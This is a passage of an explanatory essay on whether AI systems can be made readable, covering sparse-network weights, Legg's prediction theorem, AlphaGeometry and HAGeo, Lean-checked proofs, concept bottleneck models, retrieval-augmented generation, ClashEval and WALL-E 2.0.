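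Small circuits don't show that the rest of the network is readable, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights from the networks' MLP layers in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. If removing a weight raises the model's error by 10 units, and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 2, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

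By the strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights in a model by Gao and colleagues had such a rule, as did 9.6% in another sparse model. In two ordinary networks, only 1.5% and 0.4% did. Sparsity makes a large difference, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Are large matrices the best we can get?

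Some people think neural networks have no readable alternative. Every system we know with broad intelligence, whether a brain or a language model, consists of a huge number of simple connected units. Among such systems, language models are comparatively easy to study because researchers can copy them, stop them at any step and run them again, which they can't do with living neurons. On this view, language models are hard to interpret because of their subject matter, human text, and anything that predicted it equally well would be just as hard to interpret.

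The history is suggestive, but it mostly shows which systems are easy to find, since evolution and training both proceed by small improvements, which suits networks. The claim about subject matter goes too far, because the sparse models had much smaller circuits than ordinary networks with the same predictive ability. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from how a network arranges its knowledge, for instance in superposition. But these were small models and simple tasks, so the result doesn't show how much simpler a large model could be.

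Finding programs is a more practical obstacle. If each line of a program could take 1,000 forms, there would be 10³⁰ programs of ten lines. A small change to a weight usually changes a network's error slightly, so training can find which direction reduces the error, but a small change to a program often breaks it. Many neural networks can be converted into exactly equivalent decision trees, but the trees may be enormous, and no one could have found them by searching through trees. Language models make program search easier by proposing sensible code. Still, Piriyakulkij and colleagues consider writing one large program intractable even for an Atari game, so they use many small ones.

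### Must a powerful predictor be complex?

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a limit that applies to every format. He considered programs that predict the next digit in an endless sequence of zeros and ones. The complexity of a sequence, *K*, is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that does the same job. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The theorem is:

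```
If p learns every sequence with K ≤ n, then K(p) > n − c
```

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *n* or *p*. The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor *p* and build a sequence that always does the opposite of what *p* predicts. If *p* predicts 0, the next digit is 1, and the other way round.
2. *p* gets every digit of this sequence wrong, so it never learns it.
3. A program for this sequence needs only *p* and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than *p*.
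4. If *p* learns every sequence up to complexity *n*, this sequence must be more complex than *n*. So *p* must have a complexity of at least about *n* too.

The theorem rules out a short program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some complicated sequences. Legg shows that a program that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complex its beginning. A predictor may not need to handle every possible sequence to work in the real world.

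Something can be complex in this sense and still be well organized. An encyclopedia is complex because no short program could generate it, but a reader can look up one article without reading the rest. Legg's example of a powerful enough predictor is a simple procedure plus one very long number, which contains almost all of the complexity. So the theorem doesn't settle whether people could organize a powerful predictor well enough to find what they need in it.

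### Format and size

Format mainly affects how hard it is to check one part of a system. In code, a reader can see which values a rule uses, delete the rule and run the program again. In an ordinary neural network, researchers first have to find the part, and it may have several functions. Sparse networks reduce this difference without using symbols, so having few connections and separate functions may help more than using symbols.

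The larger a system is, the more parts there are to check. If a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, PoE-World's 4,000-line model of one game takes 20 hours. A model a million times as long would take 10,000 reviewers a full working year. If it were well organized, like an encyclopedia, they could answer a particular question by reading a small part, but that wouldn't confirm that the rest contained nothing dangerous.

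A symbolic system as capable as a language model would probably be easier to trace and edit one rule at a time, but its owners would still have to find out what many of its symbols meant. People who build a small model by hand usually know what they meant by each name. When an algorithm creates the parts, the name of a variable in a program or a feature in a network is a hypothesis that needs testing.

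## Can formats be combined so that the readable part does the work?

A readable component doesn't need a language model's abilities if it can control what a more capable network does. Neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbolic components, are one attempt at this. The readable part can check a network's output, provide an intermediate step between the network and its decision, or store knowledge that the network looks up. In each case, it may determine the system's behaviour or only accompany it. People can test this by changing the readable part and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

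### AlphaGeometry

In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trinh, Wu and colleagues introduced AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems about points, lines and circles. Suppose it has to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C:

1. A symbolic engine starts from AB = AC and applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until they yield nothing new. It doesn't reach the goal.
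2. A language model reads the problem and suggests one new construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again and adds BD = DC. The triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.
4. If this had failed, the model would have suggested another construction, and so on up to a set limit.

To train the language model, the researchers had the engine draw conclusions from nearly a billion random sets of premises, which produced 100 million different theorems with proofs. About 9% of the proofs used a point that wasn't needed to state the theorem, and the model learned from these which constructions tend to help.

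The network may matter less than one would expect. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, built HAGeo, which has a similar engine but no neural network. It adds points that satisfy simple conditions, such as a point where three lines meet. Both teams used the same 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad:

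| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| The same engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 reported, 24 after correction |
| HAGeo's engine alone | 15 |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | 25 |
| HAGeo | 28 |

HAGeo's engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the network's contribution. But it does show that the symbolic engine, given enough attempts, can do most of what these problems require.

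The correction in the table concerns AlphaGeometry's published proof of a problem from 2020. One step is valid only if three particular points lie on a line, which the proof never establishes. Duan and colleagues suspect a programming mistake. They could find the error because the proof was readable, but the error also shows that the engine's approval didn't guarantee a valid proof.

Symbolic proofs aren't always readable either. Wu's method, an older technique, turns a geometry problem into large polynomial equations and gives no proof that a person could follow. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) solved 27 of the 30 problems by combining it with AlphaGeometry.

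In AlphaGeometry, a neural network decides which points to try, but the readable part, the engine, supplies every deduction, so nobody has to interpret the network to check the proof. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Someone still has to translate each problem into the engine's notation. When the researchers used the language model Gemini to do this for 44 problems that the notation could express, it succeeded with 33.

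### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems from many fields of mathematics. With the names declared beforehand, the Dallas example looks like this:

```
theorem dallas_capital
  (f1 : LocatedIn dallas texas)
  (f2 : CapitalOf texas austin)
  (r1 : ∀ x s c, LocatedIn x s → CapitalOf s c → StateCapitalFor x c) :
  StateCapitalFor dallas austin :=
  r1 dallas texas austin f1 f2
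```

The first lines give the premises, the line before `:=` states the conclusion, and the last line is the proof. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, confirms that the last line derives the conclusion from the premises, and the check is the same whether a person or a network wrote the proof.

Given the extra facts about the USA, Lean would also accept a proof that Washington is the state capital for Dallas, because the rule still doesn't require `s` to be a state. If the kernel works correctly and the proof contains no gaps or extra axioms, a checked proof guarantees that the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises and definitions, but not that they express what their author meant.

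*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that finds proofs in Lean. Its network reads the current state of a proof, suggests next steps and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. A search tries the suggestions in Lean and continues from those that work. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after several days of computation.

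To train AlphaProof, the researchers had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. A mistranslated problem was still useful for training, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. But even a valid proof of a mistranslation doesn't answer the original problem, so people wrote the formal statements for the test problems by hand.

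### Proofs with and without a checker

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) says they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version.

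Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* (2026) reports that a day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results that Lean hasn't checked.

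The proof in a paper may be wrong even when Lean has checked the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof that Lean checked, although the written proof was still wrong.

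Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much larger case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and published a paper and a Lean proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the corresponding Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

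Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case. Careful people or programs could still resolve them in a particular paper.

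It also matters whether the check happens during the search or after it. In AlphaProof, Lean tests steps during the search, so it affects which proof the system finds. For Navier–Stokes, Mint reports that the model spent about 88 hours developing its solution and then 17 hours on formalization and verification. The resulting Lean proof supports the theorem but is weak evidence about how the model found its solution.

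### Decisions that pass through named concepts

Unlike mathematics, recognizing a bird or reading an X-ray has no exact rules for a checker to apply. A concept bottleneck model makes part of such a decision readable by splitting the network in two. The first part scores concepts that people have named, and the second makes the decision from those scores alone.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues studied this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). If the first part is *g* and the second is *f*, one way to train them together is:

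```
concepts = g(x)
answer   = f(concepts)
loss     = task error + λ × ( error on concept 1 + error on concept 2 + … )
```

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to accurate concepts relative to accurate answers. Training requires examples in which people have labelled both the concepts and the answer.

Suppose a toy model grades knee arthritis by doubling its score for a narrowed joint and adding its score for bone spurs. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the grade is 2.0. A radiologist who sees that the joint isn't narrowed can change the 0.9 to 0, and the grade falls to 0.2. An ordinary network would have no such number to correct.

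In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the bottleneck did not increase error on knee X-rays. On photographs of 200 bird species, an ordinary network misclassified 17.5%, a bottleneck model trained as above 19.9%, and one with separately trained parts about 24%. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts per image reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

### Information that leaks through the bottleneck

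The concept scores fully determine the answer, because the second part receives nothing else. But a score can carry information beyond what its concept's name describes. Suppose two species both have red heads, and the first part gives "red head" a score of 0.99 for one and 0.95 for the other. A person would read both scores as "yes", while the second part could use the difference to tell the species apart. If an expert then corrected 0.95 to 1, the model might name the wrong species even though the correction was accurate.

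Researchers call this leakage. Training both parts together encourages it, because extra information in the scores can reduce the task error. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that it can also occur when the first part has never been trained on the final task, since its scores still reflect other properties of the image. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes small differences between scores, but usually lowers accuracy. Adding missing concepts to the list can recover some of that accuracy, if people know which ones are missing.

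### Concept bottlenecks in language models

A short list of concepts, such as "good food" and "slow service", may be enough to classify a restaurant review. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), by Chung-En Sun and colleagues, reports accuracy close to that of ordinary models on such tasks. In this method, a language model proposes the concepts and an automatic procedure labels the training texts, so people don't have to label each one.

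Writing text is harder, because no manageable list of concepts determines the next word. The researchers therefore added a second, unnamed channel beside the concepts. They trained it so that another network could not recover the named concepts from it, which makes it harder for the model to carry those concepts through the unnamed channel instead. Users can then steer the text by changing a concept's score. Steerling-8B, released by Guide Labs in 2026, also combines named concepts with others discovered during training and a remainder for everything else. People still have to work out what the discovered concepts mean, just as they do when translating vectors.

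When a model also has an unnamed channel, its named concepts may not determine the answer. For example, "Austin" might get 2 points from the named concepts and 5 from the unnamed channel, while "Houston" gets 2 and 1. The named concepts favour neither city, so the model answers "Austin" because of the unnamed channel. Yet a display of its active concepts might show "Texas" and "capital", which would look like an explanation. Finding out which channel determined the answer would require removing each in turn and comparing the results.

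### Knowledge kept outside the weights

A system can also keep facts in documents, notes or a database and look them up when it needs them. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common way to do this with documents, the system works as follows:

1. It splits the documents into passages and stores a vector for each one alongside its text.
2. It turns the user's question into a vector too.
3. It compares this vector with the stored ones and picks the closest passages.
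4. It puts the text of those passages into the language model's prompt, together with the question.
5. The model writes an answer.

If the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), a passage with the vector (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.96 with it, and one with (0.8, −0.6) has an overlap of 0.28, so the system would pick the first. The stored knowledge is readable, but the system uses unreadable vectors to choose which part of it to give the model. An owner who has checked every document may still get a wrong answer because the system picked the wrong passage.

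Changing a document updates a fact without retraining the network. Patrick Lewis and colleagues, who named the method in 2020, tested this on 82 political offices whose holders had changed. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, their system correctly named 70% of the 2016 office-holders. With a 2018 copy, it correctly named 68% of the 2018 office-holders. When the copy and the office-holders were from different years, accuracy was 4% to 12%. The network's weights stayed the same throughout, so the text determined most of these answers.

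A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled arrows, like the semantic network for Dallas and Texas. The graph determines the answer if a program follows the arrows and returns the last node. If the program instead copies the arrows into a prompt, the answer depends on what a language model does with them.

### When stored text and weights disagree

A model can usually answer a question from a passage it is given or from its weights, and the two may conflict. In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave six language models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, with passages in which they had altered the answer. When a model's own answer had been right, it gave the false one from the passage instead more than 60% of the time. This happened less often when the altered value was implausible, and more often when the model had given its own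 answer a low probability.

This is a problem for anyone who wants stored text to be authoritative. A model that always follows the text will repeat every mistake in it, but one that checks the text for plausibility may reject a surprising correction. If Texas moved its capital to Houston, the model might treat the update as an error. Deleting a document may not remove a fact either, because the model can still recall it if it also learned it in training.

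Neither a citation nor a written chain of thought proves where a model's answer came from. The model may cite a passage that agrees with what it would have answered anyway. Replacing "Austin" with "Houston" in the passage and checking whether the answer changes would show whether the model had relied on it.

### Rules that overrule a model's predictions

Stored knowledge can be more useful if a program applies it directly. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave a language-model agent rules learned from experience. A language model predicts whether each action will succeed. The system compares these predictions with what happens, and a language model proposes rules, such as that making a tool fails unless a table is nearby. The system also records which materials each item requires and where it has seen things. A language model then turns this knowledge into short Python functions,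 and the system keeps those that correct the most mistakes.

If a rule disagrees with a later prediction, the rule overrides it. The agent also receives an explanation and can choose another action. The researchers tested this in Mars, a survival game based on Crafter that changes familiar rules, so that cows may shoot arrows, for instance. Reward mainly counts achievements, and the score gives more weight to rare ones:

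| Agent | Average reward | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, a language model without learned rules | 4.6 | 5.2% |
| IfR, with learned rules in English | 5.5 | 7.4% |
| WALL-E 2.0 | 6.7 | 15.3% |
| DreamerV3, a neural network trained for each world | 7.9 | 10.3% |

DreamerV3 needed a million steps of practice per world, while WALL-E 2.0 used 5,600. WALL-E 2.0's learned knowledge eventually corrected 92.3% of a set of predictions the language model had got wrong. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, it completed 98% of tasks. WALL-E 2.0's advantage over IfR can't all come from writing rules as code, because it also stores other kinds of knowledge. IfR still earned more reward in all three worlds that combined two kinds of change, though by only 0.1 in one of them.

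Zhou and colleagues say that code forces the language model to follow the rules strictly, which is true of its predictions but not always of its actions. The agent can revise a rejected action only a limited number of times. After that, the system carries out the latest version even if a rule still predicts failure. In a game, this may waste a turn, but if the rules were there for safety, the system would need to stop instead.

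### Are symbols parts of thought or descriptions of it?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known advocates of neuro-symbolic AI, argues that intelligent systems need symbols as working components. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a simple network that learned to copy binary numbers but was trained only on even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it typically output 1110, because no training example had ended in 1. A rule with a variable, such as "output = x", works for any number. Newer networks can generalize much better, but the failures that Goodale and Mascarenhas found are similar.

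Silver and Mitchell, in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023), propose instead that thinking consists of sub-symbolic neural processes, which symbols describe. For example, when someone reads "peach", one pattern of neural activity represents the word and another represents the concept. On this view, symbolic descriptions let people explain their thoughts and also constrain what they infer and learn next.

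The computer scientist Richard Sutton, quoted in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), thinks adding hand-crafted symbolic elements to AI systems is "probably a mistake". He argues that methods based on search and learning, given enough computing power, have repeatedly beaten those built on human insight. HAGeo complicates this contrast because its success depends on both hand-written rules and thousands of attempts per problem.

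AlphaGeometry supports Marcus's view in a narrow sense, because the system can't work without its symbolic engine. OpenAI's manuscripts are evidence that a network can also produce substantial mathematics before anyone formalizes it. But the manuscripts are full of mathematical symbols, so they don't show that a system could work without symbols of any kind.

Scientific American also describes work by Jiayuan Mao that fits both positions. She used a network to recognize objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A network alone needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the combined system needed a tenth as many. Marcus could cite the program as a necessary part, and Silver and Mitchell could cite how much it constrained learning. Removing the program after training would distinguish these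 roles, because Mao's system could no longer answer the questions, while a network that had only learned under symbolic constraints might still be able to.
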